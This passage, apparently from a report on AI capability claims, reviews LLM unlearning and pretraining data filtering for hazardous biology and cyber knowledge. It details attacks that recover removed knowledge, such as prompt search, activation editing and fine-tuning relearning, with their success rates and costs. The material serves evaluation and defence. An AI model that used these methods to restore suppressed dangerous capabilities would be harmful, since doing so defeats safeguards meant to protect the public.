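Circuit breaking also changes internal activity, but turns it away from its original direction instead of towards a fixed target. This is the approach behind Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the formula for a close relative called MLP Breaking:

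forget loss = average of max(0, h·h_old / ‖h_old‖²)

The loss is 1 at the start, when the new activity h equals the old activity h_old. It falls to zero when the two are at right angles, and moving h further does not lower it.

These formulas all reward a change in the model's output or activity on certain text. A model can produce that change by learning to recognise the topic and disrupt its own answer, so none of the formulas measures whether the knowledge has left the weights.

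### Why a score near chance isn't enough

Researchers often test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions with four options each. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put its cost at over $200,000. Questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the benchmark covers knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind, a prerequisite for it, or a part of it.

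Li and colleagues had a good way to check that the public questions were a fair proxy. Before and after unlearning, they tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions.

The same paper introduced an early form of RMU called CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats the two names as one method. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

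Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge too. They trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would unlock an answer. On the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, the search succeeded within 50 steps. On the unlearned version, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one chip. They took this as a sign that unlearning could withstand attack, although they had tried the search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

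A low WMDP score is reasonable evidence that an ordinary model lacks the knowledge being tested, but much weaker evidence if the model was trained to score low. The test records which of four letters the model rates as most likely. If the model's activity turns to noise whenever a question mentions a dangerous virus, its choice will be close to random whether or not the weights contain the answer. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues found that changing the format of the questions could sometimes bring answers back in a model trained with an earlier unlearning method.

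### Trying to bring the knowledge back

A tester can search for hidden knowledge in four stages:

1. Prompt the model in new ways, by rewording or translating the questions, changing their format and searching automatically for text that unlocks the answers.
2. Try to read the answers from the model's internal activity, then try to reverse the change that unlearning made to that activity.
3. Fine-tune the model on a small amount of text that doesn't contain the removed facts.
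4. Fine-tune it on some of the removed facts and test it on the others.

The first three stages don't give the model the missing facts, so any answers that return must come from the weights. Łucki and colleagues ran such tests on a published version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's creators had treated. They made two more versions for comparison, one with NPO and one with ordinary refusal training on the same topics. The table shows the share of WMDP's biology questions each version answered correctly. The untreated model scored 64.4%.

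| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Automated search for a prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading answers from internal activity | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Editing internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

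The RMU results show why a tester needs to try more than one kind of attack. Reading the model's internal activity found almost nothing, as Li and colleagues had reported. Editing that activity fully restored the model's performance without changing the weights. The edited model scored 64.7%, which is 0.3 points, or about four questions, above the original score.

The ten examples came from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material, so they couldn't have taught a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. NPO resisted most of the attacks better than RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU.

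Most of these attacks require access to the model's weights. The automated prompts worked without changing the model, but the researchers used its internal activity to find them. Łucki and colleagues report that Doshi and Stickland recovered moderate amounts of knowledge using only black-box methods, such as adding examples to the prompt. Unlearned knowledge may therefore be harder to recover from a closed service than from an open-weight model.

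A model that recovers its test score also isn't always a useful assistant. Some of the prompts that restored the most multiple-choice accuracy left the model unable to hold a normal conversation. Others let it converse again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

The fourth stage is a relearning attack, and the results of a simple one are hard to interpret. If a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on a virology paper and the model then answers questions about that paper, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the paper. The tester can't tell which from the number of training steps without knowing how many steps a model that had never known the subject would need.

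*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to test whether facts were removed without teaching the model the answers. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The tester then fine-tunes the model on four fifths of them and asks about the remaining fifth. Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, for example, doesn't help the model work out the year of a particular battle. If the dates are gone, the model can only guess at the last fifth. If the model has instead learned to withhold dates, fine-tuning on some of them may lead it to give the rest.

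Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two dates the model had once known. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

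Deeb and Roger also checked that their test didn't teach the answers by accident. They invented names and birthdays, and gave the test to a model that had never seen them. After fine-tuning on four fifths of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest.

The main experiment used Llama 3 8B, another small open-weight model, and three sets of facts that it had learned in pre-training: years of events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The experiment applied three unlearning methods, gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and included only results that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The attack was small, using 628 facts, six passes through them and six learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights.

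The attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method and every set of pre-trained facts. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. When the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the dates.

For the invented birthdays, however, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. The model had to be fine-tuned on these birthdays before unlearning them, and facts it has just learned this way may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training. Many unlearning studies use invented facts because they are convenient, so their results may overstate how well a method would work on dangerous knowledge.

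The split-facts test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of its weights, training it on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others', and the test still raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. The test also works only for separate facts, which is a more serious limit for M2's developer because nobody can split the ability to write code into parts that don't help with one another.

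### Calculating the share recovered

Łucki and colleagues' result for RMU and ten unrelated examples gives the three numbers needed to calculate how much an attack recovered. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after it and 61.6% after the attack. Unlearning took away 34.5 points and the attack brought back 31.7:

share recovered = (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%

Deeb and Roger calculated their 88% differently, dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. That ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64.4%, a model that guesses on every question and scores 25% has a "recovery rate" of 25 / 64.4, or 39%. On the same assumption, a rate of 88% means a score of 56.7%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the rate to about 80%. The conclusion that most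 of the knowledge survived doesn't change, but recovery figures are only comparable if they come from the same formula.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

These methods may fail even when they imitate ignorance well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Tests of the models' answers alone could not have predicted this difference.

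In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of an answer that the model was supposed to forget. After unlearning, most of the change came from neurons that had begun to lower this probability. If unlearning had erased the knowledge, the neurons that raised the probability should have lost influence. Further training can weaken the suppressing neurons, and the neurons that support the answer are still there to supply it.

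Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical account. They divide a model's internal activity into independent patterns and rank them by how much they vary across the forget set. Unlearning mostly changes the patterns that vary most, and these are also the easiest to restore. For a pattern with variance σ², they estimate the share restored after T steps of relearning as:

share restored ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

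The constant c depends on the training set-up. A pattern with a hundredth of the variance takes 100 times as many steps to restore to the same degree. The derivation assumes that training changes the model only slightly and linearly, so it's better as an explanation than as a prediction of how long a particular attack will take.

### Starting again with fresh weights

If the old weights keep traces of the removed knowledge, a developer can replace them through distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher". Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first unlearned the unwanted knowledge in the teacher, then trained a student that started from random weights. Because the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, it could not copy knowledge that remained in the teacher's weights but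 did not affect those outputs. In some of their experiments, the student took nearly as long to relearn the removed subject as a model that had never encountered it took to learn it.

A student model trained on a teacher's outputs lacks the removed knowledge only to the extent that those outputs don't reveal it. In a test that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, a teacher treated with the unlearning method RMU solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and 62% of the permitted ones. A teacher trained instead to give every possible answer a similar probability solved 1.3% of the forbidden problems and 80% of the permitted ones. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

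Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned weights by shrinking them and adding random noise, then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

In this formula, α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage takes more computing to repair but leaves less for an attacker to recover. In the language and arithmetic experiments, models treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train from scratch and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

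The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, and attacked the resulting model in seven ways. It relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than models with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training. They may be right, but testing this would require a larger experiment.

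### Newer methods and who has tested them

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that fine-tune the original weights. None of the methods it reviews produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten, although several recent methods make the forgotten knowledge harder to recover.

CIR (Sondej and Yang, 2025) removes the most widely shared patterns from each unlearning step, so the changes fall on patterns more specific to the forget set. MCU, by Xiao and colleagues, builds the same idea into the forget loss. SSIUU, by Yang and colleagues, penalises the growth of neurons that work against an answer. Choi and colleagues keep the usual forget losses but change how each training step adjusts the weights. REPO, which Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) describe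 in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trains a model until a second network can't tell the model's internal activity on toxic text from its activity on harmless text.

| Method | What it removed | Attack | Result | Tested by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIR with MLP Breaking | WMDP biology | Fine-tuning on 80% of the facts | 22.1% before the attack, 29.7% after | Yes, by Xiao and colleagues |
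| CIR and MCU with MLP Breaking | WMDP biology | Fine-tuning on 80% of the facts | 22.8% before, 26.4% after | Apparently not |
| SSIUU | Facts about celebrities | Fine-tuning on 10% of the facts, or on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% before; 5% to 15% after | Apparently not |
| UNDO | Korean; multiplication and division | Up to 500 steps on the removed material | Close to a model that never learned it | Apparently not |
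| Spectral unlearning | Invented authors | Relearning | Less recovery than with standard training steps | Apparently not |
| REPO | Toxic language | Ten toxic or 1,000 harmless examples; edits to activity; automated prompts | Less toxicity returned than with rival methods | Apparently not |

The two WMDP results are the most relevant to dangerous knowledge. In the same experiments, the attack raised the biology score from 26.7% to 49.8% after unlearning with plain RMU, recovering 62% of what unlearning had removed. With CIR and MCU, it recovered 9%. On cybersecurity, it recovered 90% with plain RMU and 18% with CIR and MCU. Xiao and colleagues found that adding MCU to CIR also reduced recovery on two other models, with eight and nine billion weights.

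The biology experiment may overstate MCU's advantage over RMU. RMU cut the MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, far more damage than Li and colleagues had reported on a different model, so a better-tuned version might have done better against MCU. MCU's results also depended on how many patterns it removed. Removing two instead of eight raised the biology score after the attack from 26.4% to 36.7%. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on relearning and left jailbreaks to future work, but Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the knowledge RMU had hidden with prompts alone.

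The other results are less informative about weapons or hacking. REPO removes a style of language, and it was tested on models with at most about two billion weights. The spectral unlearning tests used newly taught facts about invented authors, and Deeb and Roger found that newly taught facts are easier to remove. SSIUU did well when the attack used 10% of the facts, but when the attack used 30%, recovery on one of the two models tested rose from 5% to 29%.

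Outside tests matter because earlier defences did badly in them. Deeb and Roger ran their split-facts attack on a RepNoise model from the method's creators, using many different training settings, and reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. Sharpness-aware minimisation, another technique, is meant to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Lee and colleagues found that it weakened considerably under longer attacks, and Xiao and colleagues found its benefits inconsistent. CIR's independent result is encouraging, but it comes from a single team whose own method builds on CIR.

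### The claim that unlearning supports

A developer can say that certain attacks, at a certain budget, did not recover the knowledge. For M2, with invented figures, the claim might read:

As of 1 December 2026, unlearning has cut M2's score on 1,000 four-choice questions about malware techniques from 70% to 27%. Testers with access to the weights tried automated prompts, edits to the model's internal activity and fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated texts. They also fine-tuned M2 on the facts behind 800 of the questions, for up to 5,000 steps at six learning rates. No attack raised the score on the other 200 questions above 31%.

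An outsider refutes this claim by scoring 50% with the same attacks. Scoring 50% after 50,000 training steps doesn't refute it, but shows that the removal offers no protection against an attacker with that budget. Casper and colleagues pointed out, in discussing tamper-resistant training, that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. A developer whose claim concerns an attacker with $1,000 should therefore let its testers spend at least that much.

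With only 200 questions, a score of 31% has a margin of error of about six points, so the attack may have recovered anything from nothing to nearly a quarter of what unlearning removed. The developer could run the test five times, holding back a different fifth of the facts each time. That would cover all 1,000 questions and cut the margin to about three points.

Even a perfect result would cover only the model's knowledge of facts, while M2's original claim was about writing working programs. A model can forget the names and histories of malware techniques and still program well, so the developer would still have to test the unlearned model on the 50 programming tasks.

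Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, where the developer could serve the unlearned version to the public and keep the full version for approved researchers. An attacker who gets past the public version's filters and refusals still has to restore the removed knowledge, and can't do so by editing the model's activations or fine-tuning it. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, it has to repeat the relearning tests through that service, because fine-tuning on ten harmless-looking examples was enough to undo RMU.

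## Claims that the model never learned it

Ten unrelated examples could undo RMU because the knowledge was still in the weights. If a developer instead filters a subject out of the training data, the weights should hold nothing for an attacker to uncover. Filtering is therefore the best support for a claim that an ability is missing. But the developer has to decide what to filter before pre-training, and filtering works much better for specialised facts than for general skills.

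### Two stages of filtering

The most detailed public test is Deep Ignorance, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the team needed a way to check most of them with little compute.

The first stage looks for keywords. A language model picked out key terms from the WMDP forget set, 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest can go to a second stage, where a small classifier checks whether the text is about the unwanted subject. This keeps harmless documents, such as a school lesson that mentions pathogens, in the training data. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

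O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional material. One model trained on the unfiltered data. The "strong" filter relied on keywords alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the second phase, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

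*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44% and its recall at 98%. The filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but 56 of every 100 documents it removes are harmless. The 2% it misses could matter too. If a training set contained a million hazardous documents, the filter would miss 20,000, nearly as many as the forget set contains.

### What the filtered models didn't know

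O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

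The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

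Filtering training data worked less well for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into behaving badly. They suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, whereas being abusive or agreeing to help with a crime takes no special knowledge. It is therefore easier to support a claim that a model never learned a laboratory technique than a claim that it never learned to be abusive.

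The researchers also added deliberately false biology to the training text, to misinform the filtered models as well as keep information from them. This often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because even false biology taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

### The price of 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the forget set itself for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They judged the models resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as the best treatments applied after training had lasted. They also fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The Wikipedia result is the better evidence that the knowledge was absent, because the models could not have learned it from that text.

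The long attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip-hour. The attacker in M2's claims, with $1,000, could afford more than seven times as much training, and the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined for gpt-oss, with $1 million, could afford more than 7,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many.

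They expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle. Dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute in WMDP, and would take expert help. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into collecting such text affects the result of training on it. Until someone finds out, a developer can't safely assume that a lack of data will stop an attacker who can easily afford the chips.

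### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a 1,000-question test from the abstracts of biology papers and gave it to the models with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Models that also had circuit breaking usually failed even with the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking cover different weaknesses. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences they tested worked.

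How much this matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is true for someone who understands the passage, but a novice who can't follow a technical paper may gain a good deal from a model that can explain it. The researchers' questions didn't test this, because they were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

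The developer of a closed service could make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and letting only approved users connect it to a database of the missing material.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole article, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

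They labelled a sample of text using the internal features of a larger model, then trained a classifier with 224 million weights to label the rest. Replacing each medical token with a placeholder worked better than letting the new model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them.

The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and became slightly worse at biology.

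A developer shouldn't quote 7,000 as a measure of how hard the filtering is to undo. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as one treated with RMU, and the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. Larger models of every kind took less fine-tuning to restore, as a share of pre-training, but the drop was steepest for RMU.

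Filtering could leave a model too ignorant to recognise the questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Refusal may be easy to learn when the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

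Rathi and Radford flipped some token labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made token filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, and a large enough model will still learn most other subjects from what remains, though less well.

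### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

If labels are unreliable, a developer can let the model learn the subject but try to confine it to one part of the network and delete that part later. Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training then treated each article in one of three ways:

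- If the article was labelled as biology, only the reserved part learned from it.
- For a sample of the other articles, the reserved part was off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- For everything else, the whole network learned as usual.

At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

This method tolerates missing labels because the model still processes an unlabelled biology article mostly with the part that is already good at biology, so most of what it learns from the article is stored there. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.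 The leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In the Wikipedia test, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the model's performance after SGTM, compared with 13 million after RMU. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science was equally hard to reverse, but SGTM kept more of the model's knowledge of those subjects. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, will be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge.

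*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a separate small module for each sensitive subject. After a single training run, a developer can switch each module on or off. The paper uses four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which allow 16 combinations. Offering five of these combinations through filtering would have taken five training runs. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering in what it removed and what it kept.

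GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data. With the modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as one that had completed 85%. Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is knowing ordinary English, so even the 60% may reflect less knowledge of the removed subjects than it appears to.

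Switching a module off doesn't remove it from the developer's computers. Someone who steals the complete weights gets the virology module too, so a claim that the weights lack the knowledge is true only of a copy from which the developer has deleted the module. GRAM is also still experimental, and *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* notes that Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has not applied it to production models.

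### Training against the subject

Filtering leaves a model's behaviour on the missing subject to chance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained the model against some of the removed text. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model less likely to produce the most medical of these documents. That step used the same crude forget loss as gradient difference. This loss often damages a finished model, but it did little harm here, possibly because ordinary training kept reinforcing everything else.

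They then counted the tokens of medical papers needed to bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

| Method | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
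| DETER | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from three times to 20 times. That trend is promising, but 2.09 million tokens is still a tiny amount. One chip would process it in about 14 minutes at the speed of the attack on the Deep Ignorance models, which were nearly seven times larger. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past 2.09 million tokens, DETER's lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

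One of their side experiments shows that a model's score before an attack can overstate how much knowledge was removed. Training software maintains running averages that guide each step. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model appeared to know far less about medicine than when the averages were separate. Nearly all of that difference vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and in the larger of the two models tested this way, the knowledge came back sooner than it did with separate averages.

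### How far the results carry

The five methods have faced different attacks on models of different sizes:

| Method | Largest model | Effect of labelling errors | Result of hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | Not measured | Resistant throughout 305 million tokens |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Even small error rates weaken it considerably | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
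| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Under 2% of unlabelled Spanish leaked, with up to 40% unlabelled | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | Better than filtering with half the labels missing | Similar to filtering, but tested with only about 0.5 million tokens |
| DETER (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | Not measured | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for document filtering |

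The last column is a poor basis for ranking the methods because the studies measured recovery differently. Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens in one study, but 100,000 tokens undid it in another. The first study tested whether the model could answer questions about hazardous biology. The second tested only whether it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and some of that recovery may have come from learning how such papers are written. Medicine is also a much broader subject than hazardous biology, so more of it remains after filtering. A developer that reports how many tokens its filtering withstood should therefore say what counted as recovery.

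Nobody has published a comparable test at the size of today's leading models. The trends so far are encouraging, since token filtering, GRAM and DETER all had a larger effect, relative to an unfiltered model, as models grew. But larger models learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can pick up a dangerous skill from the few documents that filtering misses.

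There is less evidence from developers' own models. In one experiment, Anthropic filtered harmful material from the training data of a medium-sized model and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful knowledge. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the 8.7 points above chance. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss-120b, but Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so their tests don't show how much hazardous knowledge the filter kept out of the model.

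### A claim about the past and a claim about the present

"The model never learned it" combines a statement about the training data with one about what the model can do now. Suppose M2's developer had left lock-picking out of the training data. With invented figures, the claim might read:

> Before training M2, we removed every document our filter flagged as about lock-picking. Reviewers then read 3,000 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, and found none on the subject. As of 1 December 2026, M2 answers 26% of 1,000 four-choice questions about lock-picking correctly. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of locksmiths' manuals, it answers no more than 35% correctly. A version trained on unfiltered data answers 70% correctly.

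The reviewers found nothing in 3,000 documents, but by the formula for a run of failures, this shows only that fewer than about 0.1% of the documents in the training set are about lock-picking. If the training set has 500 million documents, up to 500,000 could still be about it. The reviewers would learn more from reading documents that the filter had only just let through.

The test scores therefore have to provide most of the evidence for the claim. An outsider with the weights could refute it by repeating the fine-tuning and scoring 50%. Few developers could afford to train a second full-sized model for comparison, but two small models trained on the same two sets of data would at least show whether the filter works. The claim doesn't cover what the model can do when a user pastes in a page of a manual.

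### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that reads and generates DNA. Its developers used this kind of filtering to keep the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses, which suggested that the filtering had worked.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried to restore the ability in the version with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned it on some viruses and tested it on close relatives they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, it predicted the held-back species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pre-training. The restored ability transferred much less well to more distant relatives. In one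 viral family, 1,000 steps improved the measure of prediction by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Further fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours raised the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. The model was still a weak guide, since a perfect correlation would be 1, but it performed nearly as well as ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Wei and colleagues say their findings don't show a real-world threat.

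They also found signs that the ability had never been entirely absent. Without changing Evo 2's weights, they trained a simple formula to predict the effects of mutations from the model's internal activity, and reached a correlation of 0.159. The same method reached about 0.10 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been trained on DNA. Much of Evo 2's score probably came from the examples used to fit the formula, but the model did contribute to it. Evo 2 may have learned general rules about genes from other organisms that also hold for viruses.

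*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) later found much the same in protein models. It tested models with 8 million to 650 million weights, trained on data from which researchers had removed viral proteins. On viruses that infect humans, the filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones of the same size within 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. The smallest needed 500 steps and the largest 2,000, so filtering again seems harder to undo in larger models.

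The attack on Evo 2 used about as much computing as the one on the Deep Ignorance models, but got much further. The availability of data may explain some of the difference. Public databases hold millions of viral genomes in a standard format, so the attacker doesn't need experts to write or select the training material. Filtering offers little lasting protection when the missing data are public, plentiful and ready to use.

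### What Anthropic said about Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it described the model's hacking abilities as less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview. It added that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning efforts to lower them more than the model's other abilities.

This is a rare public statement by a leading developer that it tried to weaken one skill in a commercial model. But Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it filtered data, changed what it rewarded in training or used some form of unlearning. It says it "experimented", which doesn't mean it succeeded. It also gives no score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts, and Opus 4.7 would probably have been worse at hacking than Mythos Preview anyway, because it was less capable in general.

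Anthropic also released the model with safeguards that detect and block high-risk hacking requests, and invited security professionals to apply for verified access. A developer that was sure the ability was gone would have had less need for either measure. Much of the ability apparently remained, since Anthropic's automated attacker later completed 73% of its short hacking tasks with this model.

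The announcement therefore supports a claim that Anthropic tried to reduce the skill. To support a claim that it succeeded, Anthropic would need to publish hacking and ordinary programming scores for two versions of the model, one with the treatment and one without. If both skills fell by similar amounts, the reduction wasn't differential. To support a claim that the reduction would last even if someone stole the weights, Anthropic would also need fine-tuning tests.

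### Abilities that can't be cut out

Hacking is a hard case for any of these methods. A model that can understand a program and find and fix its bugs can also find flaws that an attacker could use. A developer could remove every article about hacking from the training data and still have a model that understands code. For example, Anthropic says it didn't train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any skill at them probably reflects general improvement. Yet Opus 5 slightly outscored even the unrestricted Fable 5.1 at finding flaws in open-source software.

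Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, there may be no way to separate them. Their cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, and removing it made the model worse at predicting such papers. This doesn't show that the model became unable to find a flaw in a program.

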